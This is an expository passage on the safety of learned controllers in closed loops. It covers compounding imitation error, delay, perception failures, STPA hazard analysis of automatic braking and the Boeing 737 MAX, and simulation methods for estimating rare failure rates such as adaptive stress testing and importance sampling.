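A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a network will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. If every mismatch counts as a mistake, ε equals 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead measured the size of the error. They proved that in some problems the learned controller's error while running grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. Up to a ceiling, this error is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the imitation error for certain stable plants, and to 2ᵀ times the imitation error for certain unstable ones.

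If we ignore the constants in the theorems, an error of 0.0001 that doubles at every step exceeds 0.8 after 13 steps. An error that grows by 5 per cent a step increases more slowly, by a factor of only about 130 after 100 steps, but its growth overtakes T² at about 220 steps. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second reaches that point in less than five seconds.

The result for stable plants is the more surprising one. "Stable" here means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both in the plant alone and in the loop with the expert. The proof relies on the learner not knowing which of two plants it faces. A simplified version has one state variable, and the plant is either

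x(next) = 1.5x + u  or  x(next) = −1.5x + u

If the expert always holds *x* at zero, the demonstrations look identical for both plants. A learned controller *u* = *kx* stabilises the first plant only if *k* is between −2.5 and −0.5, and the second only if *k* is between 0.5 and 2.5. Whatever value training produces, small errors will grow on at least one of the plants. The expert avoids this because it knows which plant it is controlling. These two plants are unstable without control. The plants in the full proof have more state variables and are stable without control, but copying the expert's demonstrated actions cancels the interaction between variables that kept them stable.

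The theorem for stable plants applies under these conditions:

- The network learns only from demonstrations, without trying its own actions or knowing the plant's equations.
- The demonstrations cover too few states to show how to correct errors in every direction.
- The network responds smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

The theorem for unstable plants holds without the third condition, so no choice of network or training method avoids the problem if the demonstrations lack the necessary information. Both theorems concern the hardest problems in a class, and many practical tasks will be easier. Simchowitz and colleagues also ran an experiment on a stable plant of the difficult kind. During training, the network's error on held-out data fell, but it performed worse in the closed loop. Random actions did better than every learned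 controller they tried, because the plant recovered from those actions by itself.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common techniques can keep errors from growing exponentially. In action chunking, the network outputs a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the network receives a new observation. If the plant is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, earlier disturbances die away during each chunk. This does not work for an unstable plant, but developers can instead add random disturbances to the expert's actions in some demonstrations and record the actions the expert intended. The data then include recoveries from small deviations, and under certain smoothness conditions developers don't have to repeat the data collection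 as they would with DAgger.

Networks that choose one action at a time do very badly in some robot benchmarks. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports that plain imitation with such networks succeeded in an average of 0.5 per cent of attempts over 51 tasks, and that the best of five modified versions reached 9.8 per cent. A shortage of data cannot fully explain such failures, because Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained similar networks on an effectively unlimited stream of simulated demonstrations, and the networks still failed almost completely on two tasks.

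### Switching between two good actions

A vehicle might be heading for an obstacle that extends 1 unit to either side of its centre. The vehicle's offset from that centre is *x*. At each step, the controller moves the vehicle 0.4 units to the right if its sensor shows a positive offset and 0.4 units to the left otherwise. From *x* = 0.01, the vehicle moves to 0.41, 0.81 and 1.21, clearing the obstacle in three steps. From *x* = −0.01, it passes on the other side. A tiny change in the input reverses the action, but both outcomes are safe.

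Suppose the sensor reads 0.5 too low at the second step. The vehicle is at 0.41, the reading is −0.09, and the controller moves it back to 0.01. If this happens at every other step, the vehicle never gets clear. Either direction would have been fine if the controller had kept to it. A test on recorded data compares each action with the one the expert happened to take, so it can't show whether the controller will keep to one direction.

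Making the network smoother does not remove the difficulty. If the controller steers left at an offset of −0.01 and right at 0.01, and its response has no jumps, it must drive straight at the obstacle at some offset in between. Averaging the left and right plans has the same result.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, observed this kind of switching in robot arms. Their networks took only the two latest camera frames as input, planned 15 actions, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before planning again. In one task, the robot jittered until time ran out, switching between pushing a T-shaped block to the right and going round to push it upwards. In a simulated kitchen, it approached a light switch, abruptly changed course towards a knob and collided.

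Zeng and colleagues traced these failures to missing memory. A person giving a demonstration remembers which plan they are following, but the two frames the network sees may not reveal it. When the robots were trained on human demonstrations, they did best if they carried out several actions before planning again. The researchers then replaced the human with a scripted expert whose choices depended only on what the network could see, and planning after every action worked best in all four simulated tasks. They describe the switching qualitatively, but their comparison of human and scripted demonstrations is a controlled test of its proposed cause.

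DAgger did not solve this problem. On a furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of a DAgger variant with 40 corrections in each. These reduced basic mistakes such as missed insertions, but the robot still repeatedly lined up a part without inserting it. The corrections came from an expert with the same hidden memory, so they contained the same ambiguity. A longer memory helped more because it let the robot react quickly without losing track of its plan. With 1,000 demonstrations, networks that saw 12 to 20 frames and replanned at least every three steps reached 93.2 per cent success, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best two-frame network.

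In the same study, compounding error strongly affected the best replanning interval when there were only 100 demonstrations, but had a modest effect with 200 or more. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that chunking helped even when the network received the full state, so the relative importance of the two causes probably depends on the task and the amount of data.

### Delay and slow sampling

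A controller acts on a measurement that is already slightly old. With fresh measurements, the controller u = −1.2x quickly brings the plant x(next) = x + u to zero. If the measurement is one step old, the same controller takes the state from 1 through −0.2, −1.4, −1.16 and 0.52 to 1.91. It keeps correcting an error that the plant no longer has, so the oscillation grows.

For controllers of the form u = −kx on this plant, the loop is stable only if *k* is positive and below a limit that depends on the delay:

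| Age of the measurement | Limit on *k* |
|---|---|
| Current | 2.00 |
| 1 step | 1.00 |
| 2 steps | 0.62 |
| 3 steps | 0.45 |

The earlier controller with *k* = 0.5 had a comfortable gain margin of four, but a delay of three steps makes it unstable.

Slow sampling has a similar effect. Suppose the controller sets the vehicle's sideways speed to −12x units per second and holds that speed until its next decision. At ten decisions a second, the vehicle moves −1.2x between decisions and the loop settles. At five, it moves −2.4x, which produces the same growing oscillation as two copies of the controller acting at once.

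Control engineers can design for known delays by including them in their calculations. Delay is easier to overlook with learned controllers, because large networks take time to compute and, as Zeng and colleagues point out, simulated robot experiments usually pause the physics while the network computes. In Jia's study, the original network took 135 milliseconds per decision on average, which would be nearly seven steps of delay at 50 steps a second.

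In Zeng and colleagues' scripted-expert experiments, which held the network and the task fixed, success fell almost steadily as the robot carried out more actions between observations. Even in slow tasks with no moving obstacles, the robot benefited from correcting its course often. The experiments measured task success, though, and a lower success rate does not mean that the loop was mathematically unstable.

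Other results, however, show that delay alone is not always harmful. In Park and Levine's experiments, networks that carried out a chunk of 25 actions without a new observation did far better than those that used a new observation at every step. Park and Levine also cite work by Lazzati and colleagues in which a network that acted at every step on deliberately old observations matched the chunking networks on human data. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes tests of such networks with observations up to 19 steps old.

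The two sets of results are probably compatible. The delayed networks had learned to predict the right action from an old observation, whereas the controller u = −1.2x treats its measurement as current. The robot tasks were also fairly tolerant of delay, since an arm under position control stays roughly where it is when nobody corrects it. An aircraft that is unstable without control would be a much harder test. Certifiers need to know the longest delay that can occur in the finished product, including when its computer is busy, and whether anyone tested the loop with that delay.

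### Perception errors that persist

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1 per cent of the frames that contain a pedestrian, and a car has ten frames in which to detect one and brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If a miss makes the next frame a miss with probability 0.9, the chance is about 0.4 per cent, or one encounter in 260. If the detector detects a particular pedestrian either in every frame or in none, the chance is 1 per cent. A test that scores each frame separately gives 99 per cent accuracy in all three cases.

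Many causes of perception errors last longer than a few frames. The National Academies list distance, low light, fog and gaps in the training data. They also describe an image classifier that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. If a dog stands in the snow, the misleading background is still there in the next frame.

The car's own movement affects how long such an error lasts. If the car fails to notice an object and carries on as before, its view may change too little to correct the mistake. The National Academies recommend that a system act to reduce its uncertainty. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, and at night it could turn up its headlights. Both actions use feedback to get a better image, but they depend on the car recognising that it is uncertain, so a detector that is confidently wrong will not trigger them.

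Cowling's experiment provides related evidence from a real loop, although its networks output wrong actions and did not necessarily misperceive the scene. In 96 per cent of its runs, the network type with the lowest held-out error never moved the arm from its resting position. Its training demonstrations included a short idle period before the human operator began to move. While the arm is motionless, the network receives almost the same image at every step, so a network that responds by staying still can do so until the time limit, and the resting position in effect becomes an equilibrium of the closed loop.

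The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure because the operator always moved eventually. In a paired comparison, removing the idle openings from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. Cowling also trained four versions of another network on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of each version's ten runs, yet the versions' held-out errors differed by only about 1 per cent. For that type of network, held-out error predicted success well among the runs in which the arm did start.

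### When feedback corrects errors

Feedback can also make a machine safer than the accuracy of its controller would suggest. Suppose every action in the lane-keeping loop is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction. If the vehicle follows a fixed plan without looking, these errors add up to a deviation of 10 after 100 steps. With the controller u = −0.5x, the loop becomes

x(next) = 0.5x + 0.1

and the deviation never exceeds 0.2 if the vehicle starts at the centre. The controller is just as inaccurate as before, but it removes half of the accumulated deviation at each step.

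Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that if the loop containing the learned controller is stable in their strong sense, the extra cost is at most a constant times the total imitation error, however long the task lasts. For u = −0.5x on this plant, the constant is 5. An average action error of 0.0001 over 100 steps adds up to 0.01, so the extra cost is at most 0.05. This stability is hard to establish because a loop that is stable with the expert may not be stable with the network that imitates it.

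An ordinary controller underneath the network can provide much of the protection against failure. In many robots, the network chooses target positions and a simpler controller moves the joints towards them. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) compares settings of this controller on a simulated task of picking up and placing a can, with three training runs per setting. A stiff, lightly damped setting gave the lowest error on held-out expert data, but also the largest joint deviations and the most failures. A softer, heavily damped setting had a higher held-out error but no observed failures.

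The experimenters also measured amplification directly by adding a small one-step disturbance to the network's action during a run and recording how strongly the arm responded. Combining this measurement with the network's error on states from its own runs distinguished the dangerous setting from the safe one, which neither kind of prediction error could do alone.

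## Hazard analysis for interactions between working parts

The robot arm kept switching between two good plans until its time ran out, though none of its parts had broken. Ordinary software can also cause an accident while every part works correctly.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Sensitive sensors in its legs had to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. It was normal for these sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software engineers had also started the program early to even out the load on the processor. The program treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

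A fault tree for "engines stop too early" would normally list failures such as a broken sensor or a failed computer, but none of these happened. An engineer can write any event into a fault tree, including a misread leg signal, but the method does not prompt anyone to look for it.

Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to analysing parts separately. This method works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, have no feedback loops, and interact in ways that engineers can study one pair of parts at a time. A learned controller in a closed loop violates at least the no-feedback condition.

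The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an early version of this idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A system has "interactive complexity" if its parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has "tight coupling" if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to respond. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that added safeguards can create new kinds of accident. In 1966, for instance, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core.

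Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept these two risk factors but find Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic. He considered only one remedy, redundancy, but designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a controller usually has time to correct a mistake.

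### STPA applied to automated braking

Nancy Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous and why a controller might give them, and a failed part is only one possible reason. The method has four steps, illustrated here with a car that has automatic emergency braking. The car's neural network finds pedestrians in camera images, and a controller applies the brakes when one is in the way.

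The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, here death or injury and damage to vehicles. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Two are enough for this example:

- H1: the car gets too close to a person or object ahead.
- H2: the car slows too sharply for the traffic behind it.

"The network misses a pedestrian" is a possible cause of H1, so it does not belong on this list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes analysts overlook others. Negating each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from people and objects ahead".

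The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The braking controller commands the brakes and receives camera images and wheel speeds. The driver can also brake, accelerate or switch the system off. Above them are the manufacturer, which issues software updates, and the regulator. The diagram alone can reveal a flaw. For example, the driver may be responsible for taking over when the network stops working well, but the car has no warning to indicate when this happens.

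Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. They go through four types for each command:

| Type | Example for the brake command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path | H1 |
| Wrong | The controller brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind | H2 |
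| Mistimed | The controller starts braking too late to stop before the pedestrian | H1 |
| Too short or too long | The controller releases the brakes while the car is moving and the pedestrian is still in its path | H1 |

A command of the wrong strength, such as braking too gently, counts as a wrong command. Each entry describes the real situation on the road, regardless of what the network has detected. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists. For example, the analysts must keep the entry for a missing brake command even though the driver could brake instead, because in the worst case the driver does not.

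The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad command from another controller, or have a wrong "process model" (its internal picture of what it controls). In this car, the network's detections are part of that picture. Analysts also consider correct commands that the car carries out badly, for example because the brakes respond slowly.

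The controller can release the brakes too early even when no part has failed. Hard braking tips the front of the car down and shifts the camera's view. If the training data contain few images taken during hard braking, the network may stop detecting the pedestrian. The controller then releases the brakes, the front rises, the network detects the pedestrian again, and braking resumes. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), steady braking at 8 metres per second squared stops the car in about 14 metres. If the brakes are on only half the time, the car needs about 28 metres, and it would hit a pedestrian 20 metres away at about 8 metres per second. The network could still meet its accuracy target if tested on recordings of gentle driving.

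The handbook describes a similar scenario for a conventional automatic brake on an aircraft. While the anti-skid function is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The controller may then register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake. In both cases, the controller's action distorts the measurement that its next action depends on.

Analysts turn scenarios into design requirements and simulation cases. For the car, they might require the controller to keep braking until the car has stopped or a second sensor shows that the path is clear. But this requirement makes false alarms more dangerous, because the car could now come to a complete stop in moving traffic. Analysts therefore have to re-examine H2 in the table.

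### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, followed fixed rules that engineers had written. It was not a learned model, but it was still a controller in a feedback loop that included the pilots.

MCAS monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

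The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees throughout the flight. At one point the left read 18 degrees and the right −3. Lowering the nose would normally have reduced the left sensor's reading and ended the automatic nose-down commands, but with an error this large, the reading could stay high even when the nose was already too low.

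The pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric trim switches, but MCAS activated again a few seconds after they stopped. In the five minutes and 20 seconds before the captain asked the first officer to take over, the flight recorder logged 21 activations, totalling about 96 seconds of nose-down trim, against about two minutes of nose-up trim from the crew. The captain's inputs in effect kept the loop stable, and the recorded stabiliser position stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units (a lower number means more nose-down).

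The first officer made shorter corrections, and the balance changed within a minute:

| Seconds after 23:31:00 UTC | Trim command | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic, nose down for 8 s | 3.4 |
| 8 | First officer, nose up for 1 s | 3.5 |
| 15 | Automatic, nose down for 3 s, then first officer, nose up for 1 s | 2.9 |
| 19 | First officer, nose up for 4 s | 3.4 |
| 27 | Automatic, nose down for 8 s | 1.3 |
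| 36 | First officer, nose up for 2 s | 1.3 |
| 43 | Automatic, nose down for 4 s | 0.3 |

Meanwhile, the first officer's pull on the control column rose from 65 to 93 pounds, and the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's page *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

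A different crew had met the same problem in the same aircraft the day before. After three automatic nose-down movements, that captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and the movements stopped. When he reconnected it a few minutes later, they resumed almost immediately. He disconnected it again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. This near-experiment showed that the aircraft remained controllable once the faulty loop was open. But the captain did not tell the engineer about the cutout switches or about the stall warning that had shaken his control column for about 96 minutes, so feedback was also missing at the level of the airline.

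On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after its left sensor reached 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The flight recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, the crew used the cutout switches but then found that manual trim was not working. The two crashes killed 346 people (House Transportation Committee, *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*, 2020).

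Boeing assessed this hazard before certification. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT's conclusion that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, and it had not examined repeated false activations. It graded the hazard "Major", two steps below catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may cause the outcome applies to catastrophic hazards, so the "Major" grade allowed a design that depended on one sensor.

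A sensor gave false readings, so the case is not a pure example of an accident without a failed part, and a fault tree could have included that sensor. The more serious mistake was to treat the pilots as a barrier that would stop the fault, when they were a second controller in the same loop, working with a false stall warning and instruments that disagreed. In STPA, "MCAS trims nose down when the angle of attack is normal" would remain an unsafe control action however quickly pilots were expected to react. This judgement benefits from hindsight, and an STPA team might also have failed to consider 21 repetitions.

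Boeing changed the loop in three places. MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to an erroneous reading, and is limited so that pilots can always override it with the control column.

### Evidence for STPA and its limits

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has been compared many times with fault trees, failure mode analysis and other older methods. They report that in every comparison it found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They also say it took much less time and money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. In slides for INCOSE, a systems-engineering society, Leveson makes a similar claim about controlled studies.

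The handbook does not state how many scenarios each method found, how many analysts took part or how long they worked, and refers readers to workshop presentations instead. The claims also come from the people who developed and teach STPA. The number of scenarios is a weak measure, since a longer list may contain more trivial entries. The hidden accidents are a better test because they supply a right answer that the analysts did not choose. A convincing test of this kind would need to use several accidents and separate teams of similar skill, and count the causes each team found. Without such numbers, the case for STPA rests mainly on its logic, because it prompts analysts to consider feedback and timing, which a fault tree does not.

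STPA also produces no probabilities, and Leveson and Thomas do not think failure rates are appropriate for software or people. Analysts can rank their findings by the severity of the loss but not by how often it will happen, so an error that occurs weekly and one that occurs once a century may look equally urgent. A regulator who wants to know whether the braking system will hit fewer pedestrians than a human driver needs other evidence.

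The results also depend on the analysts. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this applies only to the ways a command can be wrong. There is no complete list of the situations that make it wrong or of the causes, so analysts have to think of possibilities such as the car's front dipping. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that new practitioners may get stuck at the scenario step, and proposes a formal structure that helps reviewers find gaps. The diagrams also usually omit purely physical relations, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread.

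Learned components make the last step harder. The false leg signals on the Mars lander were expected behaviour, so a diligent analyst could have learned about them by asking the sensor engineers. No engineer can answer a similar question about a network's weights. A network that turns camera images directly into brake commands may not have a separate process model to examine. Analysts can write "the network fails to recognise the pedestrian" in every scenario without learning when that will happen.

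The earlier steps work better because they do not require anyone to predict the network's mistakes. In Cowling's experiment, for example, the robot arm often did not move at all because its training recordings began with a pause. An analyst would probably not have guessed that cause, but "no movement command when the task requires movement" is the first type in the table. The analyst could have asked for a test or monitor for this failure without knowing its cause.

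### Complexity theory as a guide to assessment

Hazards can also arise from the organisations around a machine. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. According to Dobbe's summary, the US House of Representatives' investigation found financial pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions about technology and pilots, concealment at Boeing, conflicts of interest, and too much influence by Boeing over its own oversight. Dobbe argues that most work on AI safety still neglects such causes.

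*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) offers a framework with three layers: governance, management, and the technical work itself. Assessors trace the causes of complexity to their consequences and the failures that can follow, then look for controls that apply during design or operation. In the 737 MAX case, reliance on a single sensor would belong to the technical layer, commercial pressure to management, and Boeing's influence over its regulator to governance. The framework helps people from different industries compare cases, but it does not specify the level of complexity at which a system fails.

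Some researchers go further and would base AI assessment on complexity theory, the study of systems whose interacting parts produce behaviour that no single part explains. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that sorting AI systems into fixed risk categories assumes that causes are stable and roughly linear. A model that is low-risk on its own may become dangerous inside a larger chain of decisions, and companies may redesign products to fit a lower category without making them safer. Paz proposes that regulators map the interactions, simulate the effects of a rule before adopting it, and revise it as companies adapt.

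Kolt and colleagues also argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, because if harm spreads from system to system, waiting can multiply it, whereas the burden of early precautions often only adds up. For example, regulators could tighten a standard after interim test results show a dangerous capability.

The main objection is that these proposals contain few tests that a product could pass or fail. Manufacturers can show that a car stops within 14 metres, but it is unclear how they would show they had mapped enough interactions. Paz values simulation for revealing unintended effects but does not expect it to predict outcomes, so simulation is a poor basis for refusing a certificate. Kolt and colleagues leave the practical application of their risk thresholds to future work. Complexity theory is more useful to a certifier when equations describe the feedback loop. In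 the lane-keeping example, an engineer could use them to calculate how far retraining had shrunk the region of attraction.

In a footnote in the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas distinguish the system theory behind STPA from complexity theory, which they regard as an account of adaptive, non-linear behaviour in nature and society. They consider basic system theory sufficient for engineering. That seems right for one car's brakes, but it is less obvious for a large fleet whose cars respond to one another and learn from shared data, because the fleet's control structure can change after the analysts have drawn it.

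## Testing the whole loop in simulation and estimating failure rates

Engineers can use a hazard analysis to list dangerous commands, but not to estimate how often they will occur. Running the closed loop and counting failures would give a failure rate, but this takes far too long at the low rates aviation requires.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system runs for *n* hours without failing. If its true failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). This chance drops to 5 per cent when λn is about 3, so engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that

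failure rate < 3/n

The target for each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner is a rate below one per billion hours. Showing that a system meets it requires *n* to be about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. Hours flown in calm air provide no evidence about storms, and hours flown before a network was retrained are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different controller. The target is easier to meet for cars, but *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* still puts the test driving needed at hundreds of millions of miles.

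Simulation is cheaper than real-world testing and endangers nobody, but the same statistics apply. In plain Monte Carlo simulation, the relative error of an estimated failure rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. An error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100 billion runs if the system fails once per billion runs. To avoid needing so many runs, testers can search for failures deliberately, or make failures more common in the simulator and correct for it afterwards.

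### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a run that breaks a requirement. The tester first writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A requirement for the lane-keeping loop might be "always, the deviation is less than 1".

A formula then gives each run a robustness score. For an "always" requirement, the score is the smallest margin at any moment of the run, and for an "eventually" requirement it is the largest. When two requirements must both hold, the lower score counts. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains that a positive score means the run met the requirement, a negative score means the run broke it, and the score's size shows by how much.

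Adding a sideways gust *w* to the cubic lane-keeping loop gives

x(next) = 0.5x + 0.5x³ + w

If the vehicle starts at the centre and each gust lies between −0.25 and 0.25, different sequences of ten gusts score as follows:

| Gusts | Largest deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| +0.25 and −0.25 in turn | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| +0.20 at every step | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| +0.25 at every step | 1.05 | −0.05 |

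Random gusts would almost never cause this failure, because nearly all ten have to be close to full strength in the same direction. An optimiser finds it easily by changing the gusts a little, keeping the changes that lower the score, and repeating. If each run returned only "pass" or "fail", the optimiser would have no guidance until it found a failure by chance.

Real systems are harder to search. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that nested minima and maxima, combined with a complicated simulator, usually produce a score with kinks and many separate valleys. Testers therefore rely on trial-and-error methods that need no derivatives, and the paper tries language models in this role. Requirements that mix units cause another problem. Suppose a requirement limits both a car's road speed and its engine speed, and the margins are 10 km/h and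 500 revolutions per minute. The score is the smaller number, 10, and unless the tester rescales the two quantities, changes in engine speed won't affect it until that margin also falls below 10.

One negative score proves that the simulated loop can break the requirement. If the search finds none, a failure may still exist, because only methods that cover every possible state can rule one out. Falsification also ignores how likely a failure is, so it may find one that requires ten full-strength gusts in a row, which might never happen in the life of a fleet.

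### Adaptive stress testing

Likelihood matters because almost any vehicle can be made to crash if the surroundings are hostile enough. An oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it up as a game against the system. A learning agent chooses the disturbances at each step, such as gusts or the movements of other aircraft, and collects a reward:

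- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without one, a penalty equal to the distance by which the system missed failing

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so once the agent has found a failure, it earns more by finding a likelier one.

Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. They simulated pairs of aircraft that both carried the system. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, and the simulated pilots obeyed each first instruction after five seconds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The agent found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 encounters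 between three. Plain Monte Carlo simulation, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none.

The 18 per cent is not a collision rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the agent then made them worse. The search found no failure in the other 82 encounters, either because none was possible from those starting positions or because the search missed it, so they cannot be assumed safe.

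Many of the failures involved timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so that pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In another, instructions from the older system, TCAS, took effect only after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, so they pushed the aircraft back together. The aircraft crossed three times before the near-collision. The same kind of delayed correction made the lane-keeping loop oscillate. In encounters between three aircraft, the agent found cases where all three received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

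The method can also compare two controllers. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel and rewarded the agent for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They searched 2,700 encounters each way and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. A developer could run the same comparison after retraining a network, to look for situations the old version handled and the new one does not.

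### Importance sampling

A regulator who wants a rate needs more than a list of failures. Importance sampling provides one by drawing disturbances from a distribution in which failures are common, then giving each failure less weight to make up for it. The estimate from *N* runs is

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ wᵢfᵢ, with wᵢ = p(run i) / q(run i)

Here fᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of the run in real operation, and *q* is its probability under the tester's distribution.

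Suppose a drone crashes only if a strong gust and a sensor dropout happen on the same flight. Each occurs independently on one flight in 1,000, so the true crash rate is one in a million. The tester simulates 1,000 flights and gives each event a probability of one half. About 250 of these flights crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, so the estimate is 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, which is one in a million. Its standard error is about 5 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than 300 million flights for the same precision.

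Subset simulation reaches rare events in stages instead. The tester might first find the tenth of all runs that come closest to failing, then generate more runs like these and find the worst tenth again. After six stages, the remaining runs represent the worst one in a million. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that included interviews with practitioners, reports that companies already test driving systems with similar techniques but have trouble when a scenario has many variables.

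### How a sampler can hide a failure mode

Suppose the drone also crashes whenever ice blocks its air-speed sensor, which happens on two flights in a million. The true crash rate is then three in a million. A tester who has not thought of ice leaves it at its natural frequency, so it has only a 0.2 per cent chance of appearing in any of the 1,000 simulated flights. The estimate stays at one in a million, a third of the true rate, and the calculated error is still about 5 per cent.

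If ice appeared on a flight with no gust or dropout, that one crash would have a weight of about 4, a million times that of the others. The estimate would jump to 0.004, more than a thousand times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Importance sampling remains unbiased, because the many low estimates and the rare huge ones average to the true failure rate, but a tester who runs the study once will almost certainly get a low estimate. If the sampler can never produce ice, the average is wrong too.

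Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested samplers on a simulated pendulum that could fall to the left or the right. One standard adaptive sampler learned to push it in only one direction, and its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54 per cent too low. The estimates varied little between ten trials, so repeating the study would not have exposed the mistake.

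Even an accurate sampler's estimate depends on the probabilities *p* that the tester supplies. If storms cause both gusts and dropouts, so that a tenth of strong gusts come with a dropout, the drone's crash rate from this cause alone is one in 10,000. The calculation that treated gusts and dropouts as independent gave a precise estimate that was a hundred times too low.

### Results for aircraft and road vehicles

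Delecki and colleagues also tested a model of the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance. The aircraft starts 578 feet up with its nose 27 degrees down, and the controller has to roll the wings level and pull up. The researchers added errors to the measured orientation and rotation rates over 200 time steps. From ten million plain Monte Carlo runs, they estimated a failure rate of 6.6 in 100,000. Their own sampler, which adapts its disturbances to the current state of the aircraft, used 50,000 runs per trial. Over ten trials, its estimates differed from the ten-million-run estimate by 9 per cent on average, compared with 74 per cent for Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. Monte Carlo would need roughly 1.2 million runs, about 24 times as many, to match the sampler's accuracy.

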